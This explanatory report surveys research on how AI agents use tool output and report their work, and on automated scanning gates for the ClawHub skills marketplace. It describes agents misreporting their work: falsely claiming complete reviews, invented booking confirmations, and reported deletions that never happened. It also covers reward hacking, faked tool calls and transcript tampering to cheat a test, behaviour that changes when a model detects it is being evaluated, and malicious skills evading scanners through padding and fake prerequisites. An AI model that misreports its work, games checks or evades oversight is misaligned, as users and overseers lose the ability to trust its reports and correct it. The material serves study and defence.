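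The agent could sometimes find the answer without the missing data. In a controlled test, it named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs with cut output and 14 of 15 with complete output, because the culprit was busy enough to show up in other outputs. It made more tool calls when the output was cut, with a median of 68 against 53. On the real recording, where the culprit was inconspicuous, the agent succeeded in 3 of 6 runs with complete output and 0 of 5 with cut output. There were too few runs to tell how much the cut reduces accuracy, and some of the runs with complete output failed for other reasons.

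Sehgal and colleagues also found a gap in how agents report to each other. Their system splits an investigation among several workers, and each worker decides whether to pass on what it found. In one set of 554 workers, 98 passed on nothing, and the system treated this as "nothing found". About half of the workers had stopped exactly at their step limit, so some of the 98 may have run out of steps.

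Marking shortened output helps, especially if the marker includes advice on what to do next. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 56,164 tool outputs received by coding agents, 518 of which carried a marker showing that the harness had shortened them. The agent's next action was a narrower query 76.9% of the time when the marker included advice, such as to narrow the query, and 44.0% of the time when it did not. The second figure rests on only 50 cases, and the markers were not assigned at random.

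Agents seem much less likely to ask for the rest of a shortened output. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) found no case of an agent requesting the second part of an overlong response in the logs of a program that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. The finding comes from one program, and the researchers could not confirm it on outside data. It is compatible with the *TurnCost* result, because a narrower query starts a new search and leaves the rest of the old output unread. Agents are therefore likely to miss limits that a tool states on page two.

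### Reports that agents leave unopened

Some harnesses save a long output to a file instead of cutting it, so the agent can open it in parts. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* using PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. Agents had to answer 158 multiple-choice questions by running simulations. They received either the simulator's report directly in the conversation or a table of contents from which they could choose sections to read.

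When given the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42–60% of runs. They usually answered from a smaller file they had told the simulator to write, which held the same values with more digits. In one example, the report lists a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file lists 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated the longer value and chose 2.750, a wrong option. When truncating led to a wrong option and rounding led to the right one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option 26 out of 35 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once out of 35.

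Because the simulator always gives the same result for the same input, the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and see where the wrong answers came from. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 agents computed the right value about as often whether they got the report in the conversation or a table of contents, but they gave that value as their answer less often with the table of contents. To rule out differences in the simulations, the researchers also stopped logged runs of GPT-5.2 after the first successful simulation and continued each run both ways. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the conversation and 61.8% with the table of contents.

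Telling the agents to round correctly did not help, although the cause looks like poor rounding. GPT-5.2 still chose the truncated value in 17 of 25 such cases when given that instruction. Naming the report as the authoritative file worked. The agents then opened it almost every time, and when they saw the right value, they answered correctly about 99% of the time. Putting the report directly into the conversation whenever it fitted had much the same effect.

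Overall accuracy can hide an agent's habit of taking tool output at face value. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in about four runs out of ten, but its score did not fall because its simulations produced the right value more often under the new arrangement. With information about which file to trust, it gained a further eight points. The study did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which may be less prone to this habit.

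Most of these errors came from agents miscopying an accurate file, not from accepting false output. In some runs, however, the agent's own file printed a different quantity from the one in the question, and the agent answered with it anyway, which is over-reading. An agent checking the web shop could make a similar mistake by asking the analyzer for a compact list of findings and reading only that instead of the full output, where the parsing failures appear.

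### When the output is false

The problems described so far can occur even when tools return correct answers. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with wrong results from three tools: a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that summarizes documents) and a code executor that runs the agent's own programs. They took normal tool results and changed only the part that mattered for the answer. A search result might name Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. A summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, might say that the Transformer uses convolution instead of attention. For the executor, they multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor of up to two and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

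The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent saw the false content and used it in its final answer. It counts both over-reliance and sensible behaviour, since people give agents a search tool because models don't know everything. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. It measures how often a false output replaced a correct answer.

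| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Altered search results misled some models even on questions with fixed answers. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered results. The researchers also tested four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, on 90 of the search questions. All four had adoption rates of about half and override rates of 33–40%. When agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, altering the results of both steps cut accuracy from about 98% to 20–26%.

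Not every override is a mistake in judgement, because the agent does not know which of its own answers are right. The 14 models solved 85.3% of the arithmetic problems without the executor. Suppose the executor is wrong once in 1,000 runs, and its errors are independent of the model's. When the two disagree, the odds that the model is wrong rather than the executor are (0.147 × 0.999) to (0.853 × 0.001), or about 170 to 1, so deferring to the executor is the right policy. Deferring would still be the better choice, at about 1.6 to 1, if the executor were wrong one time in ten.

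This defence is reasonable for small discrepancies but not for absurd ones. When the researchers replaced the search answer with the answer to an unrelated question, for example giving "11" as the German chancellor, agents adopted it in 12.6% of cases. When the researchers changed the executor's numbers by factors from about two to a hundred, agents adopted the result in 24.5% of cases. An agent that checked only the type and rough size of each result would have rejected most of these.

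For calculations, six of the models adopted altered numbers 40.2% of the time when the numbers came from the code executor and 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output in a message. There was no such gap for search results. The agents' access to tools also differed between these conditions, so the label "tool" may not explain the whole difference.

### Doubts that stay out of the answer

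Agents often noted that something was off and passed the false result on regardless. Yang, Song and colleagues read the written reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the final answer contained the executor's false number. In 88% of these runs for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, the reasoning mentioned a problem with the output. In 73% and 64% it even contained the correct value. The smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 runs, and the larger in 12 of 173. (The count of problems includes remarks about rounding and formatting, so it overstates how often the models had spotted the error itself.)

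Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search or executor results included a warning. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer, and without it the share was 1.5%. People do something similar when they look up evidence that contradicts an automated aid and follow the aid anyway. But even an agent that is right to defer to its tool could tell the user about the conflict in one sentence.

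The researchers tested three added prompt instructions on six of the models. One told the agent to compare results with what it already knew, one to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and one to disclose conflicts to the user. In the table, the "accuracy" columns show how well the agents did when the tools returned correct results, to measure any drop in performance caused by the instruction.

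| Prompt | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy | Executor: adoption | Executor: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

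Comparing tool output with prior knowledge reduced adoption of false results most for search and summaries, but it also made agents reject some correct results. Verification lowered adoption by 4 to 10 percentage points without reducing accuracy. The gain was modest, since agents still repeated 70% of the false search results. The experiment may understate the benefit of verification, because the researchers also altered the results of repeated calls.

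Reliability labels had a similar effect. When search results were labeled "Low" and models were told to consider the label, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%, with a drop in each of the six models. With the label "High", it was 74.9%. Naming the source made little difference. Adoption was 72.2% for results attributed to Reuters and 71.1% for those attributed to the social network X. Additional training on examples of resisting false results lowered adoption by a few points at best, and some versions of the training raised it.

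Labeling a result as unreliable also requires knowing that it is. The researchers knew because they had planted the errors. A search company rarely knows which of its results are false, but an analyzer that skipped 60 files has already logged that it skipped them.

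## How AI agents report more than they checked

An agent's harness logs every tool call the agent makes and everything the tools return. An overclaim is a statement in the agent's final report that this log contradicts. For example, an agent might open 340 of a web shop's 400 files and then write "I reviewed all 400 files". The tool results were accurate, and the agent already had everything it needed in its context to give the right number.

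Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe one such case in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their agent had to book a flight on a website and add it to the user's calendar. It clicked "Pay", and the browser tool returned a message that a snapshot of the page would show any changes. The agent waited without taking one, then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, waited again, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then created two calendar events with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. Someone reading the calendar would have to check the log to learn that the agent never saw a confirmation.

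In another run, an agent noted that it could not attach the employee handbook to a welcome email. Two steps later, it sent the email and told the recipient that the handbook was attached.

A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents under pressure, includes a task in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add and remove items in a Spotify account. It made the additions, gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, marked the task complete and reported only the additions. More blatantly, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota during an email cleanup, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

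### Reviews of files that nobody opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overclaim on long but feasible work, with no broken tools and no pressure to lie. Each of the five tasks in its benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks the agent to review a set of files and write a one-page brief that includes how it scoped the review. The researchers planted defects in the files.

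| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Release check on a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

One defect is a fraud alarm whose response someone has switched off. Another is a nightly backup that reports success even though its remote stage has been failing for weeks.

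The researchers tested twelve models. Eight commercial ones ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and four open-weight ones, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model tried each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The largest task would have filled 76% of the smallest context window among the commercial models, so those agents had room to read everything.

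A file counted as touched if the agent, or a subagent working for it, received a single line that appears in no other file. One search hit was enough, but seeing the file's name was not. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the report from each of these runs with the lists of touched and untouched files, and judged whether the agent had claimed a complete review, not mentioned that it left files untouched, or admitted it.

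| Run | Number of runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and left this out | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 payment files but wrote that it had read all of them, "not a sample". The defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it had not opened.

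The omissions are subtler. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. Compiling a file does not show its contents to the agent. By contrast, one Opus 5 run reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap.

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a complete review or doesn't mention that the review was incomplete. Among incomplete runs, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Counting only explicit false claims would change the ranking a good deal. Grok-4.6 made such a claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in another 54 it didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

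An agent's claim that it had reviewed everything was therefore poor evidence that it had. Agents could have made this claim truthfully in at most 366 runs, and they made it falsely in 409, so a user should have expected it to be false slightly more often than true on these tasks.

### What the unread files contained

The agents missed planted defects mainly because they had not read the relevant lines. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Runs in which the agent falsely claimed a complete review had 1.8 times the miss rate of runs in which it touched every file. The false claim hid the reason for the misses from the user but did not cause them.

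The runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where defects were harder to find even with the full set of files. The pooled figure therefore doesn't show that admitting a gap makes a review worse. The factor of 1.8 needs the same caution, since the mix of tasks probably differs between those two groups as well. Unlike the other runs, the runs that admitted a gap let their users know that some files remained unread.

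A model can also read a defective line and still miss the defect. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off on it. When the model approved the proof, it tended to restate the faulty step in its correct textbook form without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model may be recognising a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page.

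### Handing the reading to subagents

Some agents delegate part of a review to subagents and write the final report from what the subagents return. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
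| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with an untouched file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last two rows seem to conflict. Delegation made incomplete reviews much rarer, so users received fewer misleading reports overall. But when a review was incomplete, the main agent was less likely to disclose it, which may be because it did not know what its subagents had skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them in the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its tests of a new model. The rates among incomplete runs are also uncertain for some models, since Opus 5, for example, had only six incomplete runs when it had to delegate.

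Forbidding subagents seems to have made models less likely to skip files, even models that had not been using subagents. Opus 5 never delegated in the main experiment, yet it left files untouched in 61 of 100 runs there and in only 28 of 100 when the prompt told it to do all of the work itself. The three GPT-5.6 models, which did not delegate either, improved less. The researchers did not set out to test this, but telling an agent to do the whole job itself may be an easy way to get more of it done.

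### When skipping a file is reasonable

An agent asked for the main risks in a cloud configuration may sensibly search for dangerous settings without reading the list of internet addresses. OverclaimBench puts an agent that describes such a search and its limits in the admitting group. The omission group is more debatable. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra listed the parts of the program it had covered and never claimed to have read every file. OverclaimBench counted this as an omission because the agent did not mention 25 files it had not opened. For readers who consider that report acceptable, the better measure is the 52.8% of incomplete runs that contained an explicit false claim.

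The rule is too lenient in other ways. GPT-5.6-sol counted as complete because it touched all 240 proofs, but it read only 57% of the lines and wrote that it had read all 240 proofs. It still found all three defects, so partial reading can be enough. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

The rates may not hold for other work. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks and deliberately made them demanding, because simpler sets of files did not reliably lead to overclaims. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The judge is also an AI model. When it judged each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were about whether a misleading report counted as a false claim or an omission. The judge is therefore consistent, but it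 could still misread a phrase the same way each time.

### Reports from ordinary coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 reports with the logs. Each report came from a different session in a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. This category is wider than overclaims because it includes statements that merely go beyond the evidence.

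Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found a much lower rate than Yang and colleagues did. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions, for instance by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved a change. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues also count smaller errors, such as reporting 14 open tasks when there were 10. Small inaccuracies seem to be common and serious ones fairly rare, but at 2%, a team that runs 50 sessions a day would still see a serious one about once a day.

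Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated the success of its work. The share may differ among such claims that no user noticed.

Many of the agents' claims go beyond what a check showed, in the same ways that people's claims do. One agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". After seeing that Biome had checked 236 files, the agent reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line when it has found problems. Another agent pushed a fix to a website and reported that the site was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version. A third tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and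 assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it.

Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and under six minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

### How training could produce overclaims

OverclaimBench measures behaviour but cannot show what causes it. Smyth and colleagues discuss several possible causes in training. Developers train agents partly by having a person or program grade their attempts at tasks, then making the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

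A grader that sees only the final report cannot tell whether the agent did a complete review or only claimed to. It might prefer the agent that writes "I read all 240 proofs" to the one that writes "I read 74", in which case training would penalize the honest report. Some evidence supports parts of this explanation. Smyth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more correct. Yang and colleagues describe a closer parallel in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what tools would output. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge but not its accuracy. However, graders differ in how easily they are fooled. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which persuasive answers with no information about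 the task won less than 1% of comparisons before a strong AI judge.

Graders also often give one score to a whole attempt. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, runs half of the tests, reports that it ran all of them and gets full marks. Training then reinforces the false claim along with the good fix. Scoring whole attempts doesn't favour overclaims by itself, because training also makes false claims in failed attempts less likely, but it can if reports that look successful tend to score higher.

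The remaining explanation is what researchers call goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are short, the agent may always do the work it reports, so "finish the work" and "report that the work is finished" earn the same reward. A model that learned the second goal would behave correctly until it met a task with 240 proofs, where reading them all takes much more work than reporting that it has. Nobody has tested whether goal misgeneralization causes overclaims.

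The remedy probably depends on which explanation is right. If graders are being fooled, giving them the log should help. If training never separated the two goals, giving graders the log would change little unless training also included tasks long enough for agents to start skipping work.

OpenAI's experience with o3, its 2025 reasoning model, is the nearest thing to a real-world test. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training the model on infeasible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure, and reported that this reduced the problem. On OverclaimBench, the GPT-5.6 models, released later, claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled the reader in 93.6%.

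The OverclaimBench results suggest that learning to report an impossible task does not reliably carry over to admitting that some material went unread. An agent given an impossible task meets an obstacle it can learn to report, such as a missing file or an error, while an agent on OverclaimBench stops reading without meeting one. Because the tasks differ in this way, and because there is no version of GPT-5.6 without the training to compare with, the results don't establish that the training failed.

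### What developers ask for and measure

In Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave, Anthropic asks them to act consistently whether or not they think someone is testing or observing them (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Applied to work reports, this would mean that a report should be just as accurate when nobody will read the log.

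Developers have started to measure how often models falsely report success. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, gives results from one such test, in which the model has to summarise a coding session with failing tests and some missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

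On OverclaimBench, the same Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs, which is 73.6% of the runs where its review was incomplete. The two results probably differ for the same reason that o3's training may not have carried over. A failed test prints a message that the model can repeat in its summary, but an unread file produces no message, so the agent has to compare the list of files with those it has opened to notice the gap. A good score on summarising visible failures is therefore weak evidence about gaps that leave no message, and readers of a system card should look for both kinds of test.

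Progress has not been steady. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false. This differs from overclaiming unprompted, but it also gives users false statements.

Another difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. cheema discusses the November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic found, judging from readings of the model's internal states, that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, which is cheema's main complaint. A model that suspects a test may report its work more carefully than it would for an ordinary user, so the rate of false claims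 in testing could understate the rate in ordinary use.

### Comparing a report with the log

Some overclaims can be detected without AI. OverclaimBench finds unread files by searching the tool results for each file's unique lines. For the web shop, a short program could do the same and show that the agent had opened 340 of 400 files, regardless of what the agent reported. This method works only for claims about reading, and only when the set of files is known.

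Yang and colleagues built a more general check called FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra. It receives an agent's report and the log up to that point, picks out the claims it can check, and looks for evidence in the log. It works from the types of error the researchers had found in the 339 admitted cases, such as crediting a result to the wrong version of a program. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the real reports and compared it with the same model given the same material and a plain request to find unfaithful claims.

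| | Unfaithful claims found (recall) | Share of alarms that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

Much of the benefit comes from knowing what to look for. One agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but its code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, while checking with the plain request did not.

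A clean result from this check is much stronger evidence than one from a typical static analyzer. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful claims, which together with the figures in the table implies that about a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful. Of the claims it did not flag, 3.3% were unfaithful. But reports averaged nearly six checkable claims, so if the misses were independent, a report with no flags would still contain an unfaithful claim about 18% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since unfaithful claims tend to cluster in the same reports.

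The test excludes claims that the researchers could not settle, which are presumably the hardest. Some of the false alarms reflect a difference in standards. One agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file, as that command normally does. The human annotators accepted this claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file existed.

Any such check also depends on the log being genuine, so the log has to come from software that the agent cannot write to. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI agents, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

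### Checking the delivered work as well

A log can prove that an agent ran the tests, but a claim such as "the login code is safe" has to be checked against the code. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps these two kinds of evidence separate.

The system first breaks the agent's run into separate claims and links each claim about an action to the recorded tool call. For the final result, it lists requirements from the task description alone, without using the agent's report, so the agent cannot narrow the goal to something like "the supplied tests pass". Another part of the system tests the list by looking for a result that would meet every requirement but still be wrong, or one that would be right but fail. For each requirement, separate model calls then propose a check, run it on the delivered files, and review the outcome.

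An ordinary program, not a model, combines the outcomes into one of five verdicts: verified, supported by limited evidence, partly checked, unverified or refuted. A check that crashes or runs out of time counts as failed. If the only evidence for the final result is the log, the verdict is "unverified". An analyzer that followed these rules could not print just "0 findings" after failing to parse 60 files.

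Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve at a command line. For each task, the system had to pick a successful attempt from five recorded ones. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, it chose correctly 30 times. A method in which the same model scores each attempt from its transcript chose correctly 24 times. The best published version of that method, which uses a different model, was right about 28 times, so the system's advantage over it is too small to mean much. Of the 180 scores that the same-model version gave on these tasks, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided the choice.

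In one case, Agent-as-a-Verifier rejected a program that had passed the benchmark's own tests. The task was to write a fast program for a calculation on matrices (grids of numbers), and the program had to satisfy a stated equation. The benchmark checked correctness on only one random matrix of each size. Its speed test used 100 more per size but didn't check the answers. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix on which rounding made the program break the equation.

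Sun and colleagues call the attempt reward hacking, meaning that it earned the reward without doing the task. The agent delivered the program with the fault in it even though a stress test in its own log had failed on a two-by-two matrix. The label would otherwise seem harsh, because the error was on a matrix with entries above 10²³, which few users will ever need.

The system made its own mistakes on the remaining six tasks. In two, it verified a failed attempt because it compared the work with files the agent had left behind. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks, so it marked all five attempts as unverified.

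The verifier can also run while the agent is still working and send it counterexamples. With the verifier, one agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, along with 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems, up from 8, and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. Each task ran only once with the verifier and once without it, so some of the gain could be luck. The runs with the verifier also took about ten times as long, which will limit its use to work where wrongly reporting a task as done would have serious consequences.

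## When a scan result triggers a decision

Many organisations use gates, which are rules that automatically trigger an action based on one value in a check's result, such as merging a change when the analyzer ends with a success status. The rest of the result has no effect on the action, so the web shop's 60 unparsed files would not have stopped the release.

A badge works in much the same way, except that a person takes the last step. A website shows "Pass" beside a download, and a user who wants the program clicks "install".

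### Automatic approval on ClawHub

ClawHub is the marketplace for skills, which are add-ons for the agent system OpenClaw. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a task such as summarising videos. The agent follows the instructions using its own access to the user's files and accounts. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. The security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, according to *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (The Hacker News, 2026). Nearly all of the malicious skills listed a fake "prerequisite" that installed a program for stealing passwords and other data.

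In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would use VirusTotal scans to approve or block new skills automatically. ClawHub packs each new skill into one file and looks up the file's hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no AI analysis of that file, ClawHub uploads it. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model, then reads the instructions and scripts and describes what they do. If the verdict is "benign", ClawHub approves the skill automatically. Skills rated suspicious stay available with a warning, and ClawHub blocks downloads of those rated malicious. ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily.

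In the same announcement, OpenClaw told users that "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe", explaining that a skill can harm people through instructions in ordinary language, which no virus signature will match. Code Insight also reads the instructions, so it may catch such a skill. If it doesn't, the skill gets the same approval as a harmless one, because the rule depends only on the verdict.

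The headline on one audit page from ClawHub (2026) reads "Pass", followed by the name VirusTotal and the audit date. The date helps readers notice an old result, but the headline doesn't show how much the scanner examined. OpenClaw could reply that approval only means it is willing to list a skill and that users still decide what to install, but that would be a good answer only if users saw the limits of the scan when they decided.

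Sometimes the hint that a review was incomplete appears further down the page. On another skill's page, ClawHub published an AI review with only medium confidence because the code was "only partially visible" to the reviewer. The review advised people to read the full script first. That helps a person who reads that far, but a rule that checks only the verdict would treat this review like one that covered all the code.

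### Skills that got past the scanners

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

Two skills posed as assistants for the trading website TradingView and used the same fake-prerequisite trick as more than 300 skills in the first wave. ClawHub showed "Pass" for one and made the other available without a verdict.

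Another skill had its malicious command at the start of a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding to exceed scanners' size limits. VirusTotal returned a clean result. The security company JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May. Daily rescans help when a scanner's knowledge is out of date, but not when the scanner skips a file every day because of its size.

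The last two were financial schemes. One, money-radar, gave advice on banks and brokers. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a product list from the publisher's website and recommended products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change that list at any time without changing the skill's files on ClawHub, so a rescan would examine the same files as before. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token cheaply before they did.

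OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from these cases. It also belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that compete with such scanners. The cases do show that a skill could receive a "Pass" and still steal passwords, as OpenClaw had warned.

### What a stricter rule would block

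ClawHub could add scanners and block any skill that at least one of them flagged. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) provides the data needed to see what this policy would do. It compares three checks on 67,453 skills from 31 May 2026: VirusTotal, a static analysis of code and text patterns, and SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. SkillSpector looks for risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions or more access than a skill needs. An AI model then used the scanner results and other information, such as the publisher's history, and classified 206 of the skills as malicious.

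| Block a skill if this flags it | Skills blocked | Of the 206 judged malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 4,434 (6.6%) | 26 |
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 |
| Any of the three | 35,600 (52.8%) | 156 |

If ClawHub blocked skills flagged by any of the three scanners, instead of only those flagged by VirusTotal, it would stop six more malicious skills and block 30,375 more skills in total. The other 50 malicious skills would still get through, because no scanner had flagged them and the AI model had relied on other information. If ClawHub required all three scanners to agree, it would block only 468 skills. With the same scanner results, the choice of rule decides whether the marketplace loses half of its skills or fewer than one in a hundred.

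The figures in the last column are not recall. The AI model had seen the scanners' results before it judged, and humans have not confirmed the 206 verdicts as a set. A different model might judge some cases differently.

Most SkillSpector flags concern how much power a skill has. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer scored 100 because it uses the login from the user's desktop app. It does this openly, and the AI model classified it as clean. OpenClaw therefore shows SkillSpector's findings as advice and does not block skills based on them.

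A simple calculation supports that choice. Let p be the chance that a flagged skill is malicious, H the harm from letting a malicious skill through, and D the harm from blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected harm when pH is greater than (1 − p)D, which means when

p > D / (D + H)

If a stolen set of passwords is 50 times as bad as a delayed publication, ClawHub should block any skill with more than about a 2% chance of being malicious. Going by the AI model's verdicts, 2.9% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged were malicious, compared with 0.04% of those that SkillSpector flagged. The factor of 50 is invented, and at a factor of 20 a VirusTotal flag alone would not justify blocking a skill. But a SkillSpector flag alone would not justify it at almost any plausible factor.

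By the same formula, a gate can reasonably block something that is probably harmless. This becomes a problem when people take "blocked" to mean "malicious" and treat the publisher as a criminal.

### The case for automatic gates

Attackers can publish malicious skills faster than people can read them. VirusTotal (2026) analysed 314 skills from a single ClawHub user and identified all of them as malicious. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February researchers had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to one account. Once somebody has recognised the pattern, a program can stop every later copy with almost no effort.

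If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 67,453 skills, manual review would take more than 11,000 hours, or between six and seven years of full-time work. By then most of the skills would have changed. OpenClaw now scans thousands of publications a day and could not review that many by hand every day. A program also applies the same rule to an unknown publisher and to a friend of the maintainers. Koc and colleagues describe a remote control for Roku televisions, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The AI model marked it as suspicious because its description did not properly disclose its control channels, but a human colleague might have approved it.

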